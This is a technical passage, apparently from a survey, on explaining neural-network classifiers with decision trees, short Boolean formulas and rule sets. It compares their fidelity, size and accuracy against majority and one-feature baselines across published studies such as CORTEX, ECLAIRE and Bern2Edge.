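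This guarantee rules out small improvements but not large ones. The solver wouldn't search for a tree of the same size that classified 50 more samples correctly, because it would fall outside the limits. Small changes to such a tree, such as altering the class at one leaf, would often produce a slightly worse tree inside the limits, but this isn't certain.

### Seven trees for the taxiing monitor

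Joshi and colleagues applied both tools to the taxiing monitor, restricting Synplicate to trees as well. Each tree could have at most five internal nodes, which are the nodes that test a feature. Each unused node now adds 5 points to the explainability score, and each used node adds the weight of its feature: 4 for time of day, 3 for starting position and 1 for clouds. For most of the trees, the number of nodes can be worked out at least roughly from the score.

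| Accuracy | Explainability | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 24 | one node, time of day |
| 0.87 | 23 | one node, starting position |
| 0.89 | 22 | two nodes, time of day and starting position |
| 0.912 | 18 | three to five nodes |
| 0.914 | 16 | three to five nodes |
| 0.918 | 14 | four or five nodes |
| 0.92 | 10 | five nodes |

A single test of the starting position reproduces 87 percent of the monitor's decisions on the sample. Four more nodes raise this by only 5 points. For most purposes the one-node or two-node tree is probably the best explanation. A user who saw only the most accurate tree wouldn't know that such a short one was nearly as accurate.

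The first tree has as many nodes as the second and is 14 points less accurate, so the second would dominate it if explainability measured size alone. The first is Pareto-optimal only because explainability also reflects the user's preference for time of day over starting position.

A weighted sum of accuracy and explainability never selects the fifth tree. That tree is 0.002 more accurate than the fourth but loses two points of explainability. The sixth tree gains another 0.004 in accuracy and loses two more points. Any weighting that ranks the fifth tree above the fourth therefore ranks the sixth higher still.

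However, these differences are tiny. Joshi and colleagues used about 435 samples, so the last four trees differ by only three or four correct answers. A new set of samples could easily change their order, so this evidence is too weak to justify choosing a five-node tree over a three-node one.

### Public tables and small networks

Joshi and colleagues report 18 benchmarks: ten from public tables, three custom-made and five random. For each public table they trained a network with four hidden layers of seven units each and only a few hundred weights. They divided every numerical feature into three equal ranges. Each tool had 20 minutes per benchmark, which ALPO split equally between its two phases.

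Synplicate finished on two of the four benchmarks that the paper discusses in detail: the taxiing monitor and Balance Scale, a table about which way a balance tips. It found 12 Pareto-optimal trees across the two, and ALPO's first phase alone found eight of them. In the taxiing case, only one tree from the first phase was not Pareto-optimal. It fell short by one correctly classified sample, and the second phase corrected it.

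Synplicate returned nothing in 20 minutes on the other two benchmarks, Car Evaluation and Yeast. These tables have six and eight features, compared with three for the monitor and four for Balance Scale, so they allow many more possible trees. ALPO returned at least four trees for each table and proved two of them locally Pareto-optimal. When Joshi and colleagues reduced the limit to five minutes, ALPO still returned locally Pareto-optimal trees on all four benchmarks. Synplicate returned a single tree for Balance Scale and again nothing for Car Evaluation or Yeast.

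The trees for these networks were less accurate than those for the monitor. According to the paper's plots, they agreed with the network on roughly 65 to 75 percent of samples for Balance Scale, 65 to 85 percent for Car Evaluation and 50 to 70 percent for Yeast. The most accurate tree for Car Evaluation uses all five nodes and tests a car's safety, the number of people it holds and its maintenance cost. Five nodes seem too few to describe even the very small Yeast network well. The three ranges per feature may also be too coarse, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these two limits.

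### A tolerance of 25 points

Joshi and colleagues don't assume that any tree matches the black box exactly, which is an improvement on the earlier experiments. To keep the sample small without this assumption, they set ε to 0.25 and δ to 0.1, which gives 90 percent confidence that a tree's accuracy on the sample is within 25 percentage points of its true fidelity.

This tolerance permits large errors. The best taxiing tree scored 0.92, so its true fidelity could be as low as 0.67. A Yeast tree that scored 0.70 could agree with the network on only 45 percent of inputs. The seven taxiing trees scored between 0.73 and 0.92. That 19-point spread is smaller than the tolerance, so the guarantee can't establish that the highest-scoring tree is more accurate than the lowest-scoring one.

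The actual errors are probably much smaller. For a single tree chosen in advance, 435 samples would usually give an estimate within about 3 points. But the tools choose the best of an enormous number of trees, so the chosen tree's score is likely to be somewhat too high, because part of it is luck. A test on new inputs would remove this bias, but the paper reports none. ALPO's first phase could also use a much larger sample, since it only runs each tree on the inputs. Only the formula in the second phase becomes harder to solve as the sample grows.

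Joshi and colleagues also deliberately keep the first phase from proposing a tree with no tests, which would give every input the same class. Such a tree is useless as a description of a classifier, but its accuracy would have been a baseline for judging how much the first node adds.

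## Which baselines an accuracy figure has to beat

If a lender's network refuses 80 percent of applicants, the formula "always refuse" has a size of 1 and a fidelity of 0.80, but it doesn't explain why the network refused one applicant and approved another. A fidelity of 0.80 is therefore no achievement for this network, though it would be a fair result for one that approves half of its applicants.

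The majority baseline is the score of the best constant answer. For task accuracy, it is the share of the most common true label. For fidelity, it is the share of the network's most common answer. These shares can differ. For example, a network might approve 90 percent of applicants in a table where only 70 percent repaid.

A constant can also be the right explanation. In pacX's explanation of the decision tree for fish, "false" was the correct formula for animals without fins. The majority baseline for those animals is 100 percent, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that the search works.

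### Class shares in the standard tables

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists 48,842 people, of whom 76.07 percent earn $50,000 a year or less, according to the notes in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. The repository's *Iris* page lists 50 flowers from each of three species. Its *Zoo* (1990) table lists 101 animals, including 41 mammals, 20 birds and 13 fish.

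A pacX formula describes only one class, so the baseline it has to beat is always answering "false", which is correct for every input outside that class. The table assumes that the network predicts each class as often as that class appears in the labels.

| Table | Commonest class | Score of "false" | pacX accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.1% | 76.1% for high income | 0.69 |
| Iris | 33.3% | 66.7% for any species | 0.85 |
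| Zoo | 40.6% | 59.4% for mammals, 87.1% for fish, 96.0% for amphibians | 0.89 |

The pacX formulas were 7 points less accurate than this constant on Adult but 18 points more accurate on Iris. The Zoo result of 0.89 could be good or poor, depending on which class the formulas describe. The one that Neider and Ghosh print appears to describe mammals, and if all the others do too, 0.89 is well above the baseline.

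These comparisons are rough because pacX explained the network near single inputs. The network's answers there may have been split in quite different proportions, which Neider and Ghosh don't report. The accuracy of 0.69 on Adult would beat the baseline by 19 points if the answers around those inputs were split evenly, but would fall 21 points short if they were split 90 to 10.

A search can easily return a formula that is less accurate than a constant prediction. pacX, for example, drops the constant formula "false" after a single counterexample, and later formulas have to fit counterexamples that are not a representative sample of inputs. One of the studies of language-model classifiers described below does report a majority baseline.

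### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, makes an allowance for unequal classes:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the formula and the network would agree if their approvals were independent but each kept the same approval rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

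If a network approves 20 of 100 applicants, a formula that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 0.80, because it matches the network on the other 80. A formula that approves 20 applicants, including 10 of those the network approves, also has a fidelity of 0.80, because it wrongly approves 10 and wrongly refuses 10.

For the second formula, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. For the constant, the expected agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80, so kappa is 0. The second formula's higher score is justified because it identifies half of the people the network approves.

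Kappa doesn't replace the majority baseline. If the Adult network and the pacX formulas both gave "high income" to 24 percent of people, a fidelity of 0.69 would mean a kappa of about 0.15. The formulas would then agree with the network more often than chance, but less often than a rule that always answers "low income". Readers could calculate both kappa and the majority baseline from four counts (how often each combination of yes and no from the formula and the network occurs), but Neider and Ghosh don't give these counts.

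### Rules that use one feature

Beating a constant is a low bar on many public tables. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that look at a single feature. His program, 1R, divides the range of each numerical feature into a few intervals, gives each interval its commonest class, and keeps the feature that makes the fewest errors. Holte compared it with C4, then a leading program for learning decision trees, on 16 tables. He trained both on two thirds of each table, tested them on the rest and averaged 25 random splits. These are the accuracies, in percent, for half of the tables:

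| Table | Commonest class | One feature | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Votes in Congress | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Hypothyroid | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Hepatitis | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Breast cancer (286 patients) | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Over all 16 tables, the one-feature rules were 5.7 points less accurate than the trees. Without the chess and soybean tables, the difference was 3.1 points. Most features in those two tables have only two values, or fewer values than there are classes, so a rule that uses one feature can sort examples into only a few groups. In the chess table, 35 of the 36 features are yes/no.

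The hypothyroid rule is 97.2 percent accurate, only 2 points above the baseline. On the hepatitis and breast cancer datasets, the one-feature rules (1R) were less accurate than always predicting the most common class, and Holte found that few learning systems of any kind had beaten that baseline by more than 2 points. *In Defense of C4.5* replies that the difference in accuracy between 1R and decision trees is small in absolute terms but significant.

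A rule with one feature can still have many branches. The mushroom rule has nine, so its size is one or nine depending on whether you count features or branches.

Researchers still use several of these tables to test explanations. On the voting table, the sufficient sets described earlier needed three to five votes to guarantee a neural network's prediction, while a single vote predicts a member's party 95 percent of the time. On Adult, the error rates on the University of Toronto page correspond to an accuracy of 80.5 percent for 1R and 85.9 percent for the best method listed. One feature therefore gives about half of the best method's improvement over a constant prediction. If an explainer finds a short, accurate formula on such a table, the reason may be that the table is easy to predict from a few features.

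### Short formulas fitted to the labels

Finding the best short formula for a table takes a much larger search when the formula can combine any of the features. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) uses answer set programming, in which the user writes a problem as logical rules and a solver searches for solutions. The paper's rules define what counts as a formula and how to evaluate it on each record. For a given maximum length, the solver finds the formulas with the fewest errors and returns the shortest of them. Each occurrence of a feature, "not", "and" or "or" adds one to a formula's length.

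The paper made each numerical feature a yes/no feature by splitting it at the median. It then ran the search on half of the records and measured the error on the other half. As the length limit rose, the error kept falling on the first half but levelled off on the second, and the paper used a length near where it levelled off. The table adds the error of always predicting the more common label, which the paper leaves out.

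| Table | Records | Length | Error | Error of a constant | Lowest error cited from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 683 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 351 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The breast cancer result is impressive because four yes/no features are enough to avoid almost nine tenths of the errors made by always predicting the same class. Calling the formula's error on the credit data "comparable" to a neural network's makes that result sound much stronger than it is, because the network is only 6 points more accurate than approving everyone. The formula is 3 points more accurate than approving everyone, and the standard error with 500 test records is 2 points.

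The reported errors are probably also slightly too low, because Jaakkola and colleagues chose the length using the same half of the records on which they measured the error. They describe this choice as cross-validation.

The credit formula rejects only applicants who have an overdrawn account, want a longer loan than most, and are not managers. Although it has only three features, the paper's English version of it is slightly wrong. It lists having money in the account as a reason for approval, but the formula also approves people who have no account.

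Short formulas have a statistical advantage too. With k yes/no features there are 2ᵏ kinds of record, and the best formula for a sample can pick the commoner label separately for each kind. Its error on the sample therefore looks too good. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that, with n records, the lowest error on the sample is on average at most

½ · √(2ᵏ / n)

below the lowest error that any formula over those features could truly achieve. For three features and 1,000 records, the limit is 0.045. For ten features it is 0.51, which is no guarantee at all.

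### Seven more tables, and twelve after that

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, let the solver choose the thresholds as well. They compared their formulas with random forests and with XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the earlier ones. This time they kept a tenth of each dataset out of the search, including the choice of length, and repeated the test for each tenth. The table gives the average length of the formulas.

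| Table | Median as threshold | Threshold chosen by the solver | Interval chosen by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Breast cancer | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| German credit | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Heart disease | 4.2 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hepatitis | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Student dropout | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, but it gives the range of the differences. The formulas came within 1 point of the reference methods on bank marketing and were 4 points behind on German credit, the largest gap. One of the formulas with intervals predicts diabetes for people aged 25 to 60 with a glucose reading of 128 to 196.

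Formulas with thresholds chosen by the solver were clearly more accurate on student dropout than formulas with fixed thresholds. The solver split students at two passed course units, whereas the median is five. The fixed thresholds in pacX and Synplicate may also have reduced accuracy.

Some of these formulas make the same prediction for almost every record. One for German credit only checks whether a value is below 10,876. Only the loan amount reaches such values in this table, and very few loans are that large, so the formula approves nearly everyone. The bank marketing formula predicts that a customer will open a deposit account if they have done so before or if the sales call lasts about 13 minutes or more. It was right 88.1 to 90.3 percent of the time. In the full table about 88 percent of customers declined, so always predicting "no" would do nearly as well there, although the share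 may differ in the records left after Jaakkola and colleagues removed those with missing values.

With one free threshold per feature, the search took from two minutes to more than five days per split, while the reference methods took less than five minutes on a laptop.

The companion study *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this computation. It selects at most ten features by standard statistical methods, splits numerical features at the median, and gives each combination of values its more common label. This method is fast enough for a table with 423,680 rows.

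On the hepatitis dataset, the resulting formulas were 80.7 percent accurate, compared with 79.0 percent for XGBoost and 78.2 percent for random forests. In Holte's version of the dataset, the most common class makes up 79.4 percent of cases. If the share was the same here, always predicting that class would have been more accurate than either reference method, and the formulas would have classified about two more of the 155 patients correctly than this baseline.

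On a dataset of road accidents, a short formula with 13 literals reached 73.2 percent accuracy, 10 percentage points below the average of the reference methods (83.2 percent).

### What these formulas explain

All of these formulas explain the data. Nobody queried a neural network to find them or measured their fidelity to one. They are still a useful baseline for explanations of networks, because a formula fitted to the labels will often agree with an accurate network. The breast cancer formula is wrong on 4.7 percent of records. A network that is wrong on 3 percent can disagree with it only where one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least 92.3 percent. If a synthesised explanation of that network had a fidelity of 0.92, querying the network would have gained nothing.

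Jaakkola and colleagues describe two ways of using the same solver to explain a network but did not test them. The first queries the network on every combination of yes/no features, which rules out overfitting because no other inputs exist. This is easy for the nine breast cancer features, which have 512 combinations, but infeasible for the 68 credit features, which have up to about 3 × 10²⁰. The second queries the network only on realistic inputs and checks the formula on inputs left out of the search.

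### High fidelity with poor predictions

A surrogate can follow a network closely and still predict the true outcome badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured this for networks that predict a number instead of a class, using R², the share of the variation in a target that a model's predictions account for. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, so a model with a positive R² beats that constant baseline.

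On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a small network had an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate trained to copy the network's predictions had an R² of 0.92 against those predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs. An ordinary linear model trained on the true costs reached 0.78.

The surrogate predictably came last, because the linear model fitted to the true costs has the smallest possible error of any linear model on the records used to fit it. Likewise, among all formulas up to a given size, the one that best fits the labels has the highest task accuracy on the sample, and the one that best fits the network has the highest fidelity. The order can change only on new records.

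The size of the gap is harder to believe. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits to the same records, the gap of 0.11 is the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network leaves only 0.13 of the variation unexplained, so adding a linear formula to its output would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. The relation is only approximate on new records, but a well-trained network should not leave room for such a large linear correction. The network may have been poorly trained, or the surrogate may not have been the best linear fit.

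The abstract mentions several cases where surrogates did worse than linear models trained on the data, but only the insurance table shows a clear one. Both linear models failed completely on an artificial curve.

Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices is more convincing. Eshbaugh trained the network and its surrogate on districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity, measured as its R² against the network, was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle range, but 0.09 smaller in the richest tenth. Since fidelity was about the same in both groups, a user can't tell from it which of the two models to trust on unfamiliar inputs.

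### Replacing the network or explaining it

If a simple model trained on the data predicts well, there may be no reason to keep the network. Beyond the objection to surrogates described earlier, Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In a 2020 talk with the same title, Rudin added that interpretable models come with their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute.

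The argument depends on how much accuracy a simple model loses. In the published version of the article, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The talk makes the stronger claim that, for high-stakes decisions, interpretable models don't seem to lose accuracy, and adds that people who understand a model can find its mistakes and improve it. The results above support the first claim, since on several tables a formula with three or four features comes close to the best methods. They don't support a general rule, because the loss was 10 points on road accidents, and even the 4 points lost on German credit could matter to a lender. It therefore makes sense to try a short formula first and measure how much accuracy it loses.

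A prisoner or an outside auditor can't make a parole board switch to another model. Rudin's 2021 slides define a black box as a formula that is too complicated to understand or is proprietary. They give the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Rodriguez could have recalculated the score if it had come from a simple published formula, but a better model fitted to the same data would not explain the decisions COMPAS had already made. Prisoners and auditors need an account of the deployed model, including its mistakes, and Eshbaugh agrees that high-fidelity surrogates are informative about a model's behaviour.

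The difference matters most when the network's decisions don't follow the data. Suppose a network refuses every applicant over 60, although older applicants repay as reliably as anyone else. A formula fitted to repayment records need not include age. If 8 percent of applicants are over 60 and half of them would otherwise qualify, that formula could agree with the network on 96 percent of applicants, which is within the error limit of the pacX experiments. The other 4 percent would be the applicants refused only because of their age, so the formula would miss the rule the auditor is looking for.

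## Rule sets and the number of rules they need

The formula in the last example missed the applicants whom the network refused because of their age. Adding the rule "if age is above 60, refuse" would cover them. A rule set is a collection of such if-then rules. Each rule has one or more conditions and predicts a class when they all hold. The rules for one class together form a DNF formula. A rule set also needs a default class for inputs that no rule covers and, if its rules can overlap, a way to choose between conflicting predictions, such as a majority vote.

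### Rules and conditions

Twelve rules of four conditions and 48 rules of one condition both contain 48 literals, but readers use them differently. If the twelve rules come from a decision tree, exactly one applies to each applicant, so four conditions explain any decision. Suppose instead that each of the 48 rules gives one reason to refuse, and the default is to approve. A reader can skim the rules for a single match to explain a refusal, but must check all 48 to explain an approval. These one-condition rules also can't refuse people only when they have both a low income and a high debt. Studies therefore need to report both the number of rules and their average length.

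Reporting fidelity and size together goes back to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN queries a network and builds a decision tree of at most 15 tests from the answers. Its trees agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 percent of held-out examples from four datasets. A single test can combine several conditions, so Craven and Shavlik counted both tests and conditions. On DNA sequences, one older tree-building method used 66 tests with 455 conditions in total, while another used 155 tests with 155 conditions.

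### Reading the network's layers

Methods like TREPAN use only the network's predictions, so they work on any black box. Other methods also read the activations, the numbers that neurons in the hidden layers produce. These methods need full access to the network, but the hidden layers may already combine the features in useful ways.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method of this kind called ECLAIRE. It works as follows:

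1. Run the network on the training inputs, and record the predicted classes and the activations in every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer, fit a decision tree that predicts the network's class from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules. One might be "if neuron 3 is above 0.4 and neuron 7 is below 1.2, approve".
3. For each of these rules, mark the training inputs on which its conditions hold, and fit a second tree that predicts the marks from the original features. It might find that the conditions hold when "income is above 50 and debt is below 40".
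4. Add each such combination to the final set as a rule, with the class from the neuron rule ("approve").
5. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of the rules that apply.

Two older methods, DeepRED and REM-D, translate each neuron condition separately and then combine the translations in every possible way. If a rule has three conditions and each translates into ten alternatives, these methods produce 1,000 rules. ECLAIRE translates all three conditions together and might need only ten rules. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of training inputs, while the older methods' running time can grow exponentially.

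ECLAIRE's rule sets can still be long, partly because every hidden layer contributes its own rules. *CGXplain* argues more generally that methods that extract rules from a network's layers optimise a single goal, such as accuracy, which can lead to excessively large rule sets.

Translating a trained network into rules usually introduces some errors. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) proposes training networks whose neurons can correspond to logical operations. If all the neurons meet a certain condition, the network translates exactly into a logical formula. This doesn't help explain ordinary networks that already exist.

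### Fewer rules with more in each condition

In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to run networks on small, low-power chips. They trained a compact "student" network to imitate a larger one and extracted rules from the student's first layer. Each condition in a rule requires a weighted sum of features to lie between two bounds, for example "income minus 0.9 times debt is between 5 and 40".

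They compared the rules with published results for the older methods on MAGIC, a table of 19,020 records from a gamma-ray telescope with ten features. The original network had three hidden layers.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.4 | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| REM-D | 3,617 | 5.4 | 89.4% | 78.6% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.8 | 89.4% | 84.6% |
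| Bern2Edge, wider coverage | 44 | 1.9 | 91.8% | 84.4% |
| Bern2Edge, fewer rules | 24 | 1.9 | 94.6% | 82.8% |

The DeepRED figure is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 9,799, so combining every translation must have produced more than 20,000 rules in at least one run.

Bern2Edge needed a ninth as many rules as ECLAIRE for about the same task accuracy, but its conditions contain more. On MAGIC, each weighted sum can include three features, so the 44 rules contain up to about 245 weighted terms. ECLAIRE's rules contain about 1,500 simple conditions, which makes the Bern2Edge set about six times smaller by this measure. Bern2Edge's conditions are also harder to read, for the same reason that Bjørner and colleagues avoided comparing features that measure different things. The count of 44 rules apparently leaves out a fallback decision tree, up to four levels deep, that classifies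 inputs no rule covers and could add up to 16 rules.

The fidelity figures are hard to compare because Bern2Edge's appear to measure agreement with the student, while ECLAIRE's measure agreement with the original network. Oddly, 24 rules had higher fidelity than 44 but lower task accuracy, possibly because fidelity was measured only on inputs to which some rule applies.

For the Adult table, Gamal El-Din and colleagues report task accuracy and coverage but no overall fidelity. The weighted sums for this table include up to seven features. Their shortest set has 29 rules, averaging 1.7 conditions each, and covers 84 percent of the test cases. With the fallback tree it is 83.1 percent accurate, compared with 84.3 percent for the student. These accuracies are consistent with the two agreeing on anywhere from 67 to 99 percent of people. Holte's one-feature rule is 80.5 percent accurate on this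 table, less than 3 points lower than the rules with the fallback tree.

### Task accuracy under the name of fidelity

In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) translate a network into a logic program whose rules lead from the features to the first hidden layer, then through each later layer to the class. They test it on two artificial tasks, each with ten random features. In one, the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5. In the other, it depends on whether an odd number of the first three are.

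The paper defines fidelity by comparing the program's task accuracy with the network's, so it doesn't measure how often the two agree. In the best result on the two-feature task, the network was 96.3 percent accurate and the program 94.0 percent, so they could agree on anywhere from 90.3 to 97.7 percent of inputs. On the three-feature task, the accuracies were 91.9 and 83.4 percent, so agreement could be anywhere from 75 to 92 percent.

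Trieu and Son give no rule counts for these experiments, but they say that the program grows in proportion to the network and may be hard to inspect by eye. The best networks had 128 hidden neurons, although four rules with two conditions each completely describe the two-feature task.

The tasks do show why reading the layers can help. An ordinary decision tree fitted to the data was only 84.4 percent accurate on two features, and on three it was little better than guessing, at 52.3 percent. Such trees choose one feature at a time, and here no feature predicts the class on its own. A hidden neuron can combine several features, which gives the rule search a better starting point.

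*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rule sets to copy networks on three clinical tables, and it also reports task accuracy. The rules' accuracy mostly levelled off slightly below the network's, but on data unlike the training data the rules were more accurate than the network. As with the loan formula, this higher accuracy is a defect in an explanation, because rules that are 5 points more accurate than the network must disagree with it on at least 5 percent of inputs.

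### Six extractors on the same networks

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, compared their method with five others on eight public tables. All six built rules to reproduce the predictions of the same networks. These are the averages over 100 runs for the German credit table, where the networks had two hidden layers and were 73.9 percent accurate:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
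|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN | 2.0 | 9.5 | 0.331 |
| CORTEX | 12.2 | 4.4 | 0.875 |
| Plain decision tree | 38.0 | 6.9 | 1.000 |
| C4.5-PANE | 205.0 | 9.0 | 0.862 |
| REFNE | 569.5 | 1.9 | 0.651 |
| TREPAN | 1,515.2 | 19.3 | 0.832 |

REFNE has the shortest rules and RxREN has the fewest, but both have poor fidelity. CORTEX looks like a good compromise, with about 53 conditions in total.

Kopanja and colleagues built the rules from the test records and apparently measured fidelity on the same records. A tree that can grow freely will always reproduce a network on the records used to build it, which would explain the plain tree's perfect fidelity on all eight tables. The other fidelity scores may be too high for the same reason, and the fidelity of CORTEX on new applicants is probably below 0.875. Its rules had a task accuracy of 0.695, while approving everyone would score about 0.70.

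CORTEX also gives up some fidelity by design, because it weights errors on the rarer class more heavily. If the network refuses 20 of 100 applicants, approving one it refused has a weight of 100/20 = 5, and refusing one it approved has a weight of 100/80 = 1.25. CORTEX then labels a group "refuse" whenever the network refused more than a fifth of its members. It would therefore label a group "refuse" even if the network approved three quarters of its members, and would disagree with the network on those three quarters.

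The TREPAN row is almost certainly wrong. It lists five times as many rules as there are test applicants, and TREPAN averaged between 1,505 and 1,530 rules on all eight tables. The average rises by 2 to 6 from each table to the next, in the order the paper lists them, with a standard deviation of about 885 throughout. A counter that nobody reset between tables and runs would produce this pattern. If so, TREPAN needed about four rules for the credit table, and the paper's conclusion that it produces the most rules is mistaken. The average length, about 19 conditions on every table, is probably unreliable too.

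### Rules for graph networks

A graph network classifies items that have links between them, such as research papers that cite each other. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) explains the outputs of a simple graph network, which classifies a paper by adding up weighted contributions from its words and the words in papers up to two citation steps away.

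For each paper, the method finds a sufficient set of word occurrences, as defined earlier. It then fits a decision tree, up to 12 levels deep, to the neural network's predictions. Each condition in the tree tests whether a particular word, at a particular number of steps, belongs to the paper's sufficient set. The table compares the resulting rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier method. BAShapes is an artificial graph, and the other datasets are citation networks.

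| Data | Network's task accuracy | New method: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 100% | 6 | 2.5 | 100% | 4 | 1.8 |
| Cora | 74.4% | 90.7% | 77 | 8.1 | 78.6% | 318 | 9.4 |
| Citeseer | 61.7% | 83.5% | 72 | 9.5 | 76.6% | 445 | 9.6 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 31 | 4.2 | 69.7% | 153 | 7.6 |

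The new method produces fewer rules, and they agree with the neural network more often, on all three citation networks. But nobody can apply these rules just by reading a paper and its neighbours, because their conditions refer to the sufficient set, which can't be found without the neural network's weights. The set contains an average of 67 word occurrences on Cora and 629 on PubMed.

The conditions also give the tree strong evidence of which topic the network chose, because the method computes the sufficient set after that choice and keeps only words that favour the chosen topic over at least one other. LogicXGNN's conditions don't appear to depend on the chosen topic in this way, so the comparison probably favours the new method.

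The PubMed result needs particular caution because the network's accuracy there is surprisingly high, at 99.9 percent, compared with 74 and 62 percent on the other two citation networks. If the task really is that easy in this version of the data, it is less impressive that 31 rules can reproduce the network.

### Proving that a rule holds

All these fidelity figures come from samples. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studies how hard it is to prove, given the network's weights, that a rule holds for every possible input. The problem is co-NP-complete for networks whose neurons output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. One counterexample disproves a rule, but no known method can confirm every correct rule in a reasonable time.

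Wurm's proof turns any logical formula of a standard type with yes/no variables into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some choice of values makes the formula true. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore also quickly decide whether such formulas have solutions, a famous problem with no known fast method.

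The result concerns the worst case, and solvers can still check some rules on real networks. Proving that a set of features is sufficient means checking one such rule, although finding a set for one image took over an hour on the largest networks described earlier. Wurm believes nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Craven and Shavlik mention Thrun's 1995 method, which can verify a rule against a network.

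Wurm also proves that checking a whole rule set for contradictions, or for inputs on which it does not determine the output, is at least as hard in general. Another theorem shows that no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can completely determine a network's numerical output unless that output is constant. This limit does not apply to classes. For example, the single condition "income > debt" fully describes the loan network's decisions.

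Sampling can estimate how often a rule set is wrong but can't show that it is never wrong. The estimates are especially weak for rules that rarely apply, as they are for small query regions. If a rule covers 2 percent of applicants, only about six of 300 test records will meet its conditions. Even if the rule is right on all six, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate is below 39 percent. As with small regions, the remedy is to generate inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions.

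Rules are much easier to analyse than networks. On MAGIC, Gamal El-Din and colleagues tested whether small measurement errors could change a decision, using inputs that the rules covered and classified correctly. At one noise level, they could prove that the rules' decision was stable for 42.7 percent of these inputs, but that the student network's was stable for only 16.0 percent. This is useful if the rules replace the network, but if they only explain it, proofs about the rules don't apply to the network's decisions.

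### When a rule set stops being small

The number of rules depends heavily on how well the permitted conditions fit the boundary between classes. The loan network approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt, so its boundary is a diagonal line. Rules that compare one feature with a constant can only approximate this line with steps. If applicants are spread uniformly and the thresholds are well placed, k approval rules have an error of 1/(4k + 2). Two rules give 90 percent fidelity, five give 95 percent and 25 give 99 percent, so halving the error takes about twice as many rules.

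Interactions between features can require many more rules. In the tasks that Trieu and Son used, every rule has to include every relevant feature, because a rule that omits one covers inputs of both classes. Two relevant features require four rules, and three require eight. If the class depended on all ten features in this way, a complete set would have 1,024 rules of ten conditions each.

In the CORTEX experiments on real tables, the plain tree matched the network on every test record, so its size shows how many rules it took to describe those records exactly. Dividing the number of records by the number of rules gives the average number of records each rule summarises.

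| Table | Classes | Test records | Plain tree: rules | Records per rule | CORTEX: rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 2,437 | 16 | 148 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.999 |
| Page blocks | 5 | 1,642 | 34 | 48 | 18 | 4.9 | 0.979 |
| Wine | 7 | 1,949 | 144 | 14 | 22 | 4.9 | 0.857 |
| Waveform | 3 | 1,500 | 175 | 9 | 53 | 6.4 | 0.888 |
| Abalone | 29 | 1,253 | 157 | 8 | 42 | 7.3 | 0.841 |
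| Credit | 2 | 300 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 4.4 | 0.875 |
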